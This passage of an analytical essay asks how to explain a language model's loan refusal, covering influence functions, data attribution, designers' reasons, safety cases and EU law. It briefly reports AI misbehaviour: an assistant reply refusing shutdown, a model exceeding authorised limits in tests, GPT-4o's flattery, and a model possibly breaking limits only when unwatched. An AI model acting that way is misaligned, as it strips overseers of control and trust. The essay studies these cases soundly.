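Removing the example should therefore change the output by −2/4 = −0.5, to 5.5. Retraining on the other three examples gives θ = 8/3 and an output of 5.33. The estimated change has the right sign but is a quarter too small, because the formula assumes a tiny change in the example's weight and we removed the example completely. With 1,000 examples averaging 3, the estimated change for an example with correct output 4 would be off by only about 0.1 percent.

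The formula is harder to apply to large networks. A Hessian for 70 billion parameters would have about 5 × 10²¹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ended at a unique lowest point of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier, and many different sets of weights may fit the data equally well.

### Influence in language models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier studies of this kind had 300 million. In one test, they took a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down, and searched for the pre-training texts that most influenced it.

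For a model with 810 million parameters, the top texts shared words such as "existing" with the reply but had little to do with it. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America. For the largest model, the top text was a scene in which a spaceship's crew is leaving behind its lonely computer, Hal. Another was about a man close to death in a desert. These texts shared a theme with the reply but few of its words, which is evidence that the larger model wasn't just recombining sentences from its training data.

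For a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1 percent of the texts examined accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the positive influence, depending on the reply. Each text's influence was still small. Adding one more copy of a text with an influence of 0.1 would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 1.1, and even values that high were rare. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model had learned these replies from many texts together.

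They also acknowledge that they analysed only pre-trained models and searched only part of the data. They write that their results concern how a reply became part of a model's initial repertoire, not why the finished assistant gave that reply rather than another, which is the kind of question Ms A asks.

They also did not check their estimates against retraining, which was too expensive and which influence functions were already known to match poorly. Instead, they checked them against how the finished weights would move if z counted slightly more, while the weights and the other outputs stayed close to what they are now. An accurate answer to this more local question may reveal little about how the model acquired a mechanism.

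### Checking the estimates against retraining

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) compared predictions with the results of retraining. They removed a random 1 percent of the training data, retrained the model, and measured its loss on a test example, then repeated this with other random removals. They scored each method on how well it had predicted the order of the losses, with 1 meaning a perfect ranking.

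| Model | MAGIC | Earlier methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small image classifier | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2B, a language model, during fine-tuning | 0.97 | No better than guessing |

MAGIC calculates the influence exactly by working backwards through every step of the training run. Most methods predict only what an average new model would do, because the seed also affects the result. With MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom keep the seed fixed and predict what this particular model would have become with different data. Ms A needs that prediction because the bank used one particular model.

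For each output, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as the original training. At 200 chip-years per training run, explaining one refusal would take 600 to 1,000 chip-years. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) looks for ways to share this computation across many outputs. MAGIC also works only if the training procedure is smooth, meaning roughly that small changes in the weight of an example have predictable effects. Many standard procedures aren't smooth, so the developer may have to plan for smoothness before training. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate when more data was removed, and the language-model tests involved fine-tuning, not pre-training from scratch.

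For language models more generally, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the training data.

Methods sometimes give different results because they measure different things. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, used a simple classifier of clothing pictures, for which they could calculate the effects of changes exactly. The ranking of the training examples still depended on whether they measured the loss or the raw score for one answer, and on whether they removed an example or gave it more weight.

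This matters for a contrastive question like Ms A's, which asks why the model refused her rather than approving her. Suppose training on a document made the model more likely to answer forms with a single word, and so raised the raw scores of "refuse" and "approve" equally. The document would greatly influence the score for "refuse" but not the difference between the two scores, and only the difference bears on her question.

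### Matching text

Searching the training data for the words of a reply is much easier. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its own OLMo models, takes seconds to find passages in their training data that match parts of a reply word for word. Its makers warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the reply.

The warning is justified. If the bank's model writes that an applicant "has a significant gap in employment", thousands of documents may contain that phrase, and the model would probably have written it even if any one of them had been missing. A document can also influence an output without sharing any phrase with it, as the scene with Hal apparently did. A match is much better evidence when the passage is long and unusual and occurs only once in the data, because copying is then the most likely explanation.

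Still, word matching sometimes does better than influence estimates. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. TRAK, an influence method, found about 90 percent of the right documents when there was one per fact, but fewer than 10 percent when there were 50. EK-FAC, another influence method, fell from 70 to 45 percent. BM25, a standard method for ranking documents by shared words, did well throughout, but the facts contained distinctive names and words that made matching easy.

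One problem is that these methods can miss the influence of a document the model has learned very well. The gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. At p = 0.99, the gradient is a hundredth of what it would be without that factor. In the extreme case of the one-parameter network from the first section, the error is zero once the network has learned its only example. The formula then gives that example zero influence, even though θ would have stayed at 1 without it.

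Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, instead of averaging over all of them. The share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, which suggests that some of the earlier failures were due to the methods rather than a lack of influential documents.

### From documents to components

The measure f can also describe a component inside the network instead of an output. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) uses a measure of how well one component performs its function, and includes only that component's parameters in the formula. This connects an origin explanation to a mechanistic one, because it shows which documents helped to build a known part of the network.

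They studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, an induction head makes "B" more probable. They used four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, and ranked the texts from the part of training in which these heads form. Then they repeated that part of training with changes:

- When they left out the most influential texts, at most 10 percent of the total, the heads formed later or more weakly.
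- When they added extra copies of those texts, the heads formed sooner.
- Leaving out or repeating the same number of random texts had almost no effect.

Many of the influential texts looked like rubbish: repetitive XML and LaTeX code, database rows, and one meaningless string repeated over and over. The list makes sense given what an induction head does, because repetitive text provides many examples to train it on. To test this interpretation, the researchers had another language model describe the patterns in the 2,000 most influential texts and write programs to generate new texts with the same patterns. Adding these new texts to the training data raised the heads' scores by roughly 10 to 16 percent across the four models.

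But the influential texts mostly affected how fast the induction heads developed. The heads eventually reached similar strength whether the researchers removed or repeated these texts, and the heads still developed to some extent when 95 percent of the texts in the critical period had no effect on the weights. So the influential texts explain when the heads appeared, but not why the model has them at all.

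The method also misses indirect effects, such as when a document improves an earlier component that the head relies on. For models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the researchers ranked the texts but didn't retrain the models. To apply the method to the bank's model, someone would have to find the component that responds to gaps in employment. The resulting list would concern that component's general behaviour, not Ms A's refusal in particular.

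### Numbers that pass on a preference

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. After fine-tuning, the student named cats as its favourite animal more often than before. The effect did not appear when the teacher and the student came from different base models.

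A perfect attribution method would trace the student's answer to training examples like "412, 533, 654". Removing those examples would remove the preference, so the attribution would be correct, but nobody could tell from reading them what the numbers have to do with cats. Models trained on insecure code also gave surprising, harmful answers, but a reader could at least see that something was wrong with the code.

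Later researchers found part of the answer in a few places in the number lists where the teacher produced a different digit than it would have without the instruction to love cats. When they excluded those digits from the training, the preference didn't transfer. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, then looked inside the student. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights alone and learning a small correction to them. Most of the effect came from the correction acting on the word "Qwen", the model's name, in its standard system prompt.

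Nief and colleagues also found the effect fragile. A student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in up to 50 percent of its answers, compared with 9 percent before the training. That dropped to about 13 percent when they removed the system prompt at the time of the question. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA correction. They conclude that it is an artefact of LoRA, which their evidence supports for the open models they tested. Cloud and colleagues had found the strongest effects in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the same holds there.

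Even a correct list of the training examples that influenced an output may not explain why they mattered. That may depend as much on the LoRA settings and the system prompt as on the examples.

### When a list of documents explains an output

Sometimes a few training documents are enough to explain an output. A single web page explains a model's correct answer about an obscure chemist's birthday if it is the only page in the training data that states the date and a model trained without it gets the date wrong. We can see what the page contributed because the output repeats the date.

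Ms A's refusal is unlikely to be like that. No document in the training data is about her, and the tendency to mark down gaps probably comes from very many texts. One percent of 15 billion documents is 150 million, and nobody can survey that many documents, just as nobody can survey the weights. Someone would have to say what the influential documents have in common, for example that they warn job applicants about unexplained gaps. That claim might explain the refusal, with the list of documents as evidence for it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) similarly holds that the distinctive use of attribution is to learn *why* certain examples mattered.

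The developer can test such a claim by writing new documents that share the suspected feature and little else, as was done successfully for induction heads. If fine-tuning on invented warnings about gaps makes the model harsher towards files like Ms A's, and fine-tuning on similar texts without the warnings doesn't, then such warnings can have the supposed effect. This wouldn't show that the original warnings were needed.

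Ms A can't do any of this herself, and the bank probably can't either, because they would need the weights and the training data, which most commercial developers keep private. Privacy may also prevent a company from showing people the training examples, as Pfahler and Morik note of automated credit scoring. They suggest reporting the combined influence of whole classes instead. The developer could likewise report how much influence came from career advice, news or fiction, though a broad category like "career advice" includes texts that defend gaps as well as texts that warn against them.

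Even a well-tested account of the documents would answer only one version of Ms A's question. It could explain why this model refused her when a model trained without those documents would have approved her. But the same model approved Mr B, who has the same gap, so the documents alone don't explain why it refused her rather than him. And if the model gave "refuse" a probability of 0.7, no document explains why the random draw produced "refuse" instead of "approve".

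## Whether the designers' reasons explain or justify an output

The developer may be unable to trace Ms A's refusal to particular documents, but it can still say why it trained the model as it did. It might say that it filtered web pages to remove spam, and that it trained the model to follow instructions so that businesses could use it. The bank could pass this account on to Ms A. Whether it answers her depends on what she is asking:

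- What caused the model to refuse her?
- Why did the developer choose this training recipe?
- Was it right to refuse her?

A reason can explain a decision without justifying it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* reports an example by Boris Babic of the University of Toronto, in which a judge denies a prisoner parole and a court clerk explains that the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. Babic used the example to show how little an after-the-fact rationale may explain. But if the clerk is right and the judge hates orange, the shirt does explain the denial, though it doesn't justify it. In other cases, a fact that might justify a decision played no part in it. For example, a bank might refuse someone a loan because it misread their file, when that person would never have repaid.

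The designers' rationale directly answers only the question about the recipe. It needs further premises to answer either of the others.

### Why the rules are as they are

The case for asking about designers' reasons starts from the fact that studying a model's mechanism can reveal its rules without helping people make sense of them. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish inscrutable models from nonintuitive ones. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can work out in their head what it will do. It is nonintuitive if people can see the rules but can't make sense of them. They quote the law professor Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which style of shoe to advertise to people from the fruit they eat at breakfast. Anyone could follow that rule, but it doesn't show why fruit would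 have anything to do with shoes.

Suppose circuit tracing showed that the bank's model treats any gap of more than twelve months as a bad sign. Ms A could understand this and still ask why anyone should judge her that way. Selbst and Barocas think people usually settle such questions by intuition. The rule seems acceptable because a gap seems relevant to whether someone will have a steady income. Intuition draws on much knowledge that the model lacks, but it also leads people to accept false rules that seem right and reject valid ones that seem odd. It helps least with patterns nobody would have guessed, the kind machine learning is most valued for finding.

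Selbst and Barocas want an account of how people developed the model, including the options they rejected. A lender might want to minimise defaults, to maximise profit, or to reach people whom other lenders overlook. These aims lead to different choices about what the model should predict and which data it should use. People also decide what to do with a prediction, and nobody could discover that policy by studying the model. One lender may refuse everyone whose estimated chance of default is above 50 percent, while another sends everyone between 40 and 60 percent to a loan officer.

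Selbst and Barocas illustrate the value of documentation with an imaginary lawsuit. A lender's model uses social media data, predicts defaults reliably and turns down a disproportionate number of Black applicants. In court, the lead engineer can't say what social media has to do with credit, except that "the data says so". If only an intuitive link counts as a defence, the lender loses. But its records might show that the team tested the model with and without the social media data and found that including it reduced the racial disparity. That reason matters to whether the practice is acceptable, and it isn't visible in the finished model. Selbst and Barocas don't think it would automatically win the case, and they accept that some models will defy intuition and be hard to judge even with full documentation.

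Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, treat the designers' purposes as a kind of explanation in its own right. For example, we can explain why a chair has four legs and a flat seat by saying somebody designed it to be stable and comfortable. They connect this with the "design stance", one of three strategies the philosopher Daniel Dennett described for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume the thing will do what its maker designed it to do, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set without knowing how it works. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, as people often do with a chess computer.

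Loi and colleagues want those responsible for a system to publish what the public needs in order to judge whether its decisions are justified, which they call design publicity. For the bank, this would include:

| What to publish | The bank's version |
| --- | --- |
| The goal, and why it is worth pursuing | Lending to people who will repay, without discriminating |
| How the goal became something measurable | What counts as repayment, and how bad it is to turn away a good applicant compared with making a bad loan |
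| How well the system does | Error rates for different groups, and a description of the test files |
| Proof of consistency | Evidence that every file went through the same model with the same settings |

People can argue about designers' reasons without following the model's calculations. In one example, a stadium uses face recognition to keep out terrorists, and the vendor trained the system to make as few errors as possible, so letting in a terrorist counts as no worse than turning away a fan. Once the vendor has published that choice, a security expert can object to it. By contrast, telling Ms A that she would have got the loan without the gap assumes that banks should judge people by gaps.

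Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, makes a similar complaint about governments. If a child protection system told parents they could keep their child by moving house or having psychiatric treatment, the parents would have little choice but to obey and no way to question the advice. She wants governments to justify whole systems by standards the public has set through politics. Under her proposal, the public can challenge the designers' reasons even when the designers reasoned well, because it may reject their aims.

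This is a good case for making designers' reasons public, but the developer could fill in very little of the table, because it trained a general-purpose model and may never have thought about loans. Loi and colleagues say that the designers' goals should match those of the people who deploy the system, and that accountability suffers when they don't. With general-purpose models the goals usually differ, so the bank would have to supply most of the explanation.

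### From the recipe to the refusal

Anyone who offers the developer's reasons as an answer to Ms A is relying on an argument like this, which I'll-have-good-reasons defenders seldom spell out:

- The developer had good reasons for choosing the recipe.
- The recipe produced the model.
- The model produced the refusal.
- So the developer's reasons explain the refusal, or justify it.

We can call this the transfer argument, because it transfers the designers' reasons for the training procedure to whatever the procedure produced. Its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, even if we accept them. The premises are roughly true, although the random seed also helped to produce the model and a random draw helped to produce the refusal.

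The first cause in a chain doesn't always explain the final effect. In a well-known example from the philosophy of causation, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks. The boulder caused her to duck, and ducking caused her to survive, but the boulder hardly explains why she survived.

For the developer's reasons, we can state what has to hold. A reason may explain why the developer chose one recipe rather than another. It helps to explain why the model refused Ms A rather than approving her only if the other recipe would have made approval more likely. Suppose the developer left out a set of online forums because they contained too much spam. Here are two invented results for the probability of "refuse":

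| Forums left out | Forums included | What the developer's reason explains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | Why the forums are missing, but not the refusal |
| 0.70 | 0.45 | Why the forums are missing and, indirectly, part of why refusal was so likely |

The second result might occur because many employers on these forums wrote that gaps don't matter. The wish to avoid spam would then be a distant cause of the refusal. But that wish had nothing to do with gaps, so Ms A would learn only how the refusal came about by accident.

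The developer's reasons explain a tendency much better when the developer made a choice in order to produce that tendency and it had that effect. For example, the scorecard discussed earlier subtracts 15 points for a gap of more than a year. Somebody at the bank chose that number, presumably because they thought people with gaps repay less often. That belief explains the rule, which in turn explains the refusal. By contrast, nobody chose how much a gap should count in the language model.

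Designers' reasons justify an output even less well than they explain it. A medical school may have had excellent reasons to admit a student who operates on the wrong knee twenty years later, but those reasons don't justify the operation. Likewise, the developer's reasons for training a model that writes well and follows instructions have no bearing on who will repay a loan.

People can also misuse a model that has nothing wrong with it. Selbst and Barocas describe a predatory lender that uses an ordinary prediction of default to find people in underserved communities who will accept excessive interest rates. An honest lender could use the same prediction to set fair rates. So even a perfect justification of the model would not show that the lender's use of it was justified.

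### Fair procedures and wrong results

Loi and colleagues give a better argument that a justified design leads to justified decisions. They accept that any system based on statistics will refuse loans to some people who would have repaid. But they argue that if the design is justified and the bank applies it consistently, all the resulting decisions are justified, including the mistaken ones.

They base this on the work of the political philosopher John Rawls, who judged economic institutions by the results they tend to bring about. If the institutions are just and officials run them impartially, then each person's resulting share is just. In one of their examples, a hospital allocates scarce treatment by lottery, but the person in charge lets the head physician's son skip it, which is unfair to everyone else. If the hospital made an exception for everybody who wanted one, the lottery would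 no longer work. Ms A might similarly accept that the bank's system is reasonable and still ask for an exception, and the bank would have a good reason to refuse.

The bank hasn't met the conditions, though. If software picks the verdict at random according to the model's probabilities, about three in ten applicants with a file identical to Ms A's will get a loan. A lottery can be fair, but the hospital had a reason to hold one and the bank doesn't. The bank could avoid the lottery by always taking the more probable verdict, but it would still have to show that its design is justified, which is difficult when it can't observe whether the people it refused would have repaid.

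Rawls's own distinctions also cause a problem for the argument. In *A Theory of Justice*, he contrasts a fair bet, where any outcome is fair, with a criminal trial, which is meant to convict only the guilty. When a properly conducted trial convicts an innocent person, Rawls calls the verdict a miscarriage of justice even though nobody is at fault. Lending looks more like a trial than a bet, because a refusal is a mistake if the applicant would have repaid.

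Loi and colleagues could reply that repayment depends on choices Ms A hasn't made yet. They make a similar point about prisoners on parole, whose behaviour nobody could predict perfectly if they have free will. That may excuse the bank for failing to predict a particular person's choices, but it wouldn't excuse a rule that marks people down for gaps if those people repay as often as everyone else. So at best, a fair procedure gives Ms A a reason to accept that the bank treated her like other applicants, but no reason to think she was a bad risk.

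### Reliability as a justification

Someone who can't follow how a system works may still be justified in believing its results. Durán and Formanek (2018) defend this claim for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*. They start from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, its best-known defender, compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, which we couldn't expect if a bad machine had made today's by luck.

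Durán and Formanek's version of reliabilism, computational reliabilism, is the view that researchers are justified in believing the results of a reliable simulation. Evidence of reliability can come from checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements, from agreement between quite different models, from the track record of similar methods, and from expert judgement, which is rather weak alone. Simple reliabilism doesn't require people to know that a process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek want researchers to give reasons for trusting the checks. They admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

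In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the theory to machine learning and warns against equating reliability with accuracy. In 2016, the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people. It scored 0.954 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. When they assigned the labels at random and trained it again, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which they took as evidence that the original result was more than overfitting.

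Durán still considers the network unreliable. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets well but was badly wrong about how they move. Developers can also get high accuracy by selecting the data and adjusting the settings until they reach it. So to judge a system's reliability, we need to know about the methods and expertise behind it as well as its scores. The designers' rationale is useful here, because if they can give good reasons for their choice of data and tests, we have better grounds for trusting the results.

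But reliability supports every output of a system in the same way. A reliable thermometer justifies the belief that it is freezing outside without explaining why it is cold. Suppose 80 of every 100 applicants the bank refuses would have defaulted. The bank then has a fairly good reason to regard any of them as a bad risk, including the 20 who would have repaid. It would have the same reason to regard Ms A as a bad risk even if her file had been completely different, as long as the model had refused her.

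The overall figure can also hide a group for which the model does badly. Suppose 20 of those 100 people have long gaps, and only 8 of the 20 would have defaulted. The model is then right about 90 percent of the other people (72 of 80) but only 40 percent of those with gaps.

At the panel where Babic gave his example, he and Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard agreed that people overvalue mechanistic explanations. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Babic cited prescription drugs, which patients trust because of the regulators' procedures. Like London's argument about aspirin, the drug example fits lending less well than medicine, because the bank's interests differ from Ms A's.

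### The comparison with human decisions

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli argues that a machine doing a human's job should normally face the same standard of explanation as a human. We shouldn't require the equivalent of a brain scan for a neural network, just as we don't require one from a loan officer. Zerilli thinks an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified, provided that it also lets people predict what the decision-maker will do. For example, if a council bans tall buildings, it is far more useful to know that the council wanted to protect local parks and believed the ban was necessary than to see images of its members' brains during the vote.

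Zerilli applies Dennett's intentional stance to machine learning. In his sense, a network "believes" a generalisation if attributing that belief to it helps us predict its outputs. He doesn't claim that networks literally have beliefs. If we found that a tool for assessing prisoners treats Hispanic heritage as a sign of criminality, we could challenge its decisions on that basis without knowing anything about its weights.

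The bank could tell Ms A that the model treats long gaps as a sign of unreliable income. If this explanation predicts the model's decisions on new files, it gives her something specific to dispute. Zerilli says that such an explanation doesn't show that a decision was right. Someone who knows about prudent lending still has to judge whether the reason is good.

His argument is a strong defence of short explanations, but it doesn't help the developer. A loan officer's reasons for refusing Ms A would be about Ms A. The developer's rationale is more like the reasons someone had for designing the officer's training course a certain way, and those would be an odd answer if Ms A asked why the officer had refused her.

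Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, had earlier argued that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning before criticising it:

- Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
- If so, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken.
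- So that concern is mistaken.

The claim about humans has some support. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. This mistaken belief may explain the double standard, but it doesn't show which standard is right, and we might equally conclude that we should demand more of people.

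The conditional premise is easier to reject, because equally opaque decision-makers can differ in other ways that matter. A prejudiced loan officer affects the people who come to her desk, but a tendency in one model affects every applicant at every bank that uses it. Ms A can also tell an officer that she spent those fourteen months caring for her father, and the officer may reconsider. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard and specify two kinds of situation that call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

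A higher standard is also easier for a model to meet than for an officer in one respect. The bank can run the same file through the model a thousand times with small changes, but it can't test an officer this way because the officer would remember the file.

### Choices made because they worked

Even an honest account of the designers' reasons may explain little about why their choices work. In 2020, the Google engineer Noam Shazeer tested several versions of one component of the transformer, and many later language models use one of the versions that did well. In his paper, he offered no explanation for their success and jokingly attributed it, "as all else, to divine benevolence". Developers do make many choices without knowing why they work. They try several learning rates or mixtures of data and keep whatever gets the best score.

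"It scored best" explains why designers chose an option, but not why that option improved the score. It also gives no reason to expect any particular behaviour that the test didn't measure. If no test included loan applicants with gaps in their work history, for example, the scores can't explain why the model marks such applicants down. A score justifies relying on a model's output only to the extent that the test resembles the job, so good results in mathematics and programming provide very little justification for using a model in lending.

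People may also be tempted to improve a thin rationale afterwards. Selbst and Barocas note that the engineer in the lawsuit they describe could have made up a link between social media and credit, for example that people tend to have friends who are like them. This might have satisfied the court, even though she knew it might have nothing to do with the pattern the model had found. Records made at the time of the choice are more trustworthy, particularly if they include the options the team rejected.

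Some training choices do have a substantial rationale. A developer that trains a model on examples of refusing to help build weapons obviously does so because it wants the model to refuse such requests. Whether the training had that effect remains uncertain.

### Results nobody intended

An alarm clock's purpose explains why it rings at seven, but if it stays silent, we have to look at the battery or the gears to find out why.

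In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI presumably wanted it to stay within those limits and had reasons to think that the training would achieve this. Those reasons can't explain why the model went further, and if anything they make its behaviour more surprising.

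A designer's reason can still be part of the history of an unintended result. OpenAI's wish to learn from users' ratings led to a change that may have contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. If a developer rewarded a model for finishing difficult tasks, and this taught it to ignore limits that stood in the way, the wish for a more useful model would be a distant cause of that behaviour. To establish this, someone would have to change the reward and see whether the behaviour changed, since just asking the developer what it had wanted would not be enough.

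OpenAI made its decision after testing the model. That was sensible, because a rationale written before training stays the same whether or not the training goes as planned.

Designers can also take too much credit when a model behaves as they wanted. They may say a model is polite because they trained it to be, even if most models would have been polite without that part of the training.

### When the reasons are in the training data

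Designers' reasons can affect a model through the designers' choices, but some developers also put their reasons into the training itself. In 2022, Anthropic introduced a method called constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of written principles, and later training uses the results. In January 2026, the company published a much longer constitution for its Claude models, in which it tries to explain the reasons behind the behaviour it wants. Anthropic said it uses this document at several stages of training, partly by having Claude write training examples based on it.

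A reason in the training data can affect the weights directly, because the model trains on the words that express it. But this doesn't show that the reason causes a particular behaviour. The model may have learned the behaviour from the examples and separately learned to state the reason. If it quotes the constitution when asked why it refused a request, that is weak evidence either way, because training on a text makes a model better at repeating it.

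Developers could test whether the reasons given in training affect a model's outputs by training versions of the same base model on the same rule with different reasons. Suppose the rule is that a bank's assistant must not tell callers their account balance. The developers train some versions on texts explaining that callers may be impostors, and others on texts explaining that phone calls take up too much of the bank's time. They then test each version with an email from an unidentified person asking for a balance, a request to which only the first reason applies. If, across many seeds, the versions trained on the first reason mostly refuse and the others mostly answer, the reason made a difference. If all the versions behave alike, they probably learned only the rule.

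The experiments with insecure code show that a stated purpose can matter in this way. Training on the same code no longer made the model broadly harmful when the users in the invented conversations said they wanted it for a security class. However, this was the users' purpose, not a developer's reason for a rule.

Anthropic's constitution also includes a rationale that can be tested as a prediction. It warns that a model trained to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that wouldn't serve the person, might generalise and put protecting itself above helping people. A developer could test this by training models with and without the rule and looking for self-protective answers in conversations about other subjects, such as tax or plumbing.

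A reason that causes an output may still be a bad one. If a constitution described people with gaps as unreliable, and a model learned from it to refuse them, the refusals would have a clear origin explanation, but Ms A would have every right to object to them.

### Making a rationale testable

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed that developers write down what he calls a training story, which has two parts. The training goal is a description of the kind of algorithm they want the model to learn and why that algorithm would be desirable. This description has to cover how the model should work internally, because models that behave alike in training may behave differently later. The training rationale is the developers' reasons for expecting training to produce that algorithm.

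The rationale has to state the constraints that any successful model must meet. For example, a model with no training errors must fit all the training data, using an algorithm that its architecture can carry out. Many algorithms usually meet such constraints, including bad ones, so the developers also have to explain why training is likely to find the one they want. In the video game with the coin, "go to the coin" and "go to the end of the level" both earned full reward. Anyone writing a training story for that network would have had to explain why it should learn to go to the coin, and might have noticed that nothing in the training favoured this.

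The bank could write a training story if it fine-tuned the model for lending. The story's goal might be a model that estimates whether an applicant's future income will cover the repayments, and that uses work history only as evidence about that income. Its rationale might be that the fine-tuning examples include many people with long employment gaps and secure jobs whom experienced officers approved. The story could be false. If the model penalized employment gaps just as much for applicants with permanent contracts as for those with temporary ones, the bank would have good evidence that training had produced something other than the intended model.

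Researchers can rarely check what a training story says about the model's internal algorithm. They still disagree, for example, about how networks add two numbers. A training story can also sound convincing and be wrong. But unlike "we trained it to be fair", it states what the developers expect precisely enough for someone else to find the mistake.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Engineers have long written them for systems such as nuclear plants and railways. Training needs its own safety case when a model can run programs or reach other computers during training, because the model could do damage before anyone decides whether to release it.

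To make a rationale testable, a safety case has to set out the steps between the training and the safety claim. Suppose a developer argues that a model will stay within its authorised scope because training penalised it for going further. This argument assumes that the penalty taught the model to respect limits rather than to exceed them only when nobody would notice. If the safety case states this assumption, a reviewer can ask for tests in which the model could exceed its limits and has no sign that anyone is watching. If the model exceeds them, the developer has to change the training or drop the claim.

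A safety case for training could be sound even if the model marks down applicants for gaps in employment, since that tendency doesn't make training dangerous. The bank would need a separate case for using the model on loan applications, with evidence that people with such gaps are less likely to repay.

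## What the law accepts as an explanation

The European Union and the United States both entitle people like Ms A to an explanation when a lender turns them down. Authorities in both have considered whether a system's complexity excuses the lender from giving one. European legislators have also decided who may read the designers' reasons.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the court papers call CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about how the assessment worked. The firm went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it hadn't already told her.

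The firm had given CK a score and said that certain social and demographic facts about her had equal weight in it. That score suggested her credit was very good, but the phone company had heard the opposite. In 2019 a court ruled that the firm had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had done enough. CK challenged this too, and a Vienna court asked the EU's highest court what the firm had to tell her.

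Under the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision that significantly affects them rests solely on automated processing. Legal scholars had argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it does. The Court noted that the word for "meaningful" suggests usefulness in some language versions of the law, importance in others, and intelligibility in English and German, and it treated these meanings as complementary. It also reasoned that people have a right to contest such a decision and can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

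The Court therefore requires whoever is responsible for the decision to give a concise, easily understood explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar question.

### Formulas, lists of steps and trade secrets

The Vienna court's expert thought CK needed the mathematical formula behind her score, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted the firm to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over twelve months.

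The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The bank's model shows why this is sensible. A model with a hundred billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each token it reads. If Ms A's file and the system prompt come to 2,000 tokens, a full list of the operations has about 400 trillion entries, and reading one per second would take her some 13 million years. The scorecard from earlier is also a formula, but it has only a handful of numbers, so she could follow it easily.

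The Court also said that the complexity of the operations doesn't relieve anyone of the duty to explain. This duty can be met because the Court accepted a much more modest kind of explanation. It suggested that the Vienna court might be satisfied if CK learned how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The bank can do this for Ms A by running her file again without the gap. It might then tell her that the probability of refusal would have been 0.3 instead of 0.7.

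This defeats the bank's excuse in law, but some difficulties remain. The Court didn't discuss neural networks, and Dun & Bradstreet's formula may have been quite simple. The Court also didn't say how many changes a company must try, or how the company should report a decision that depends partly on a random draw.

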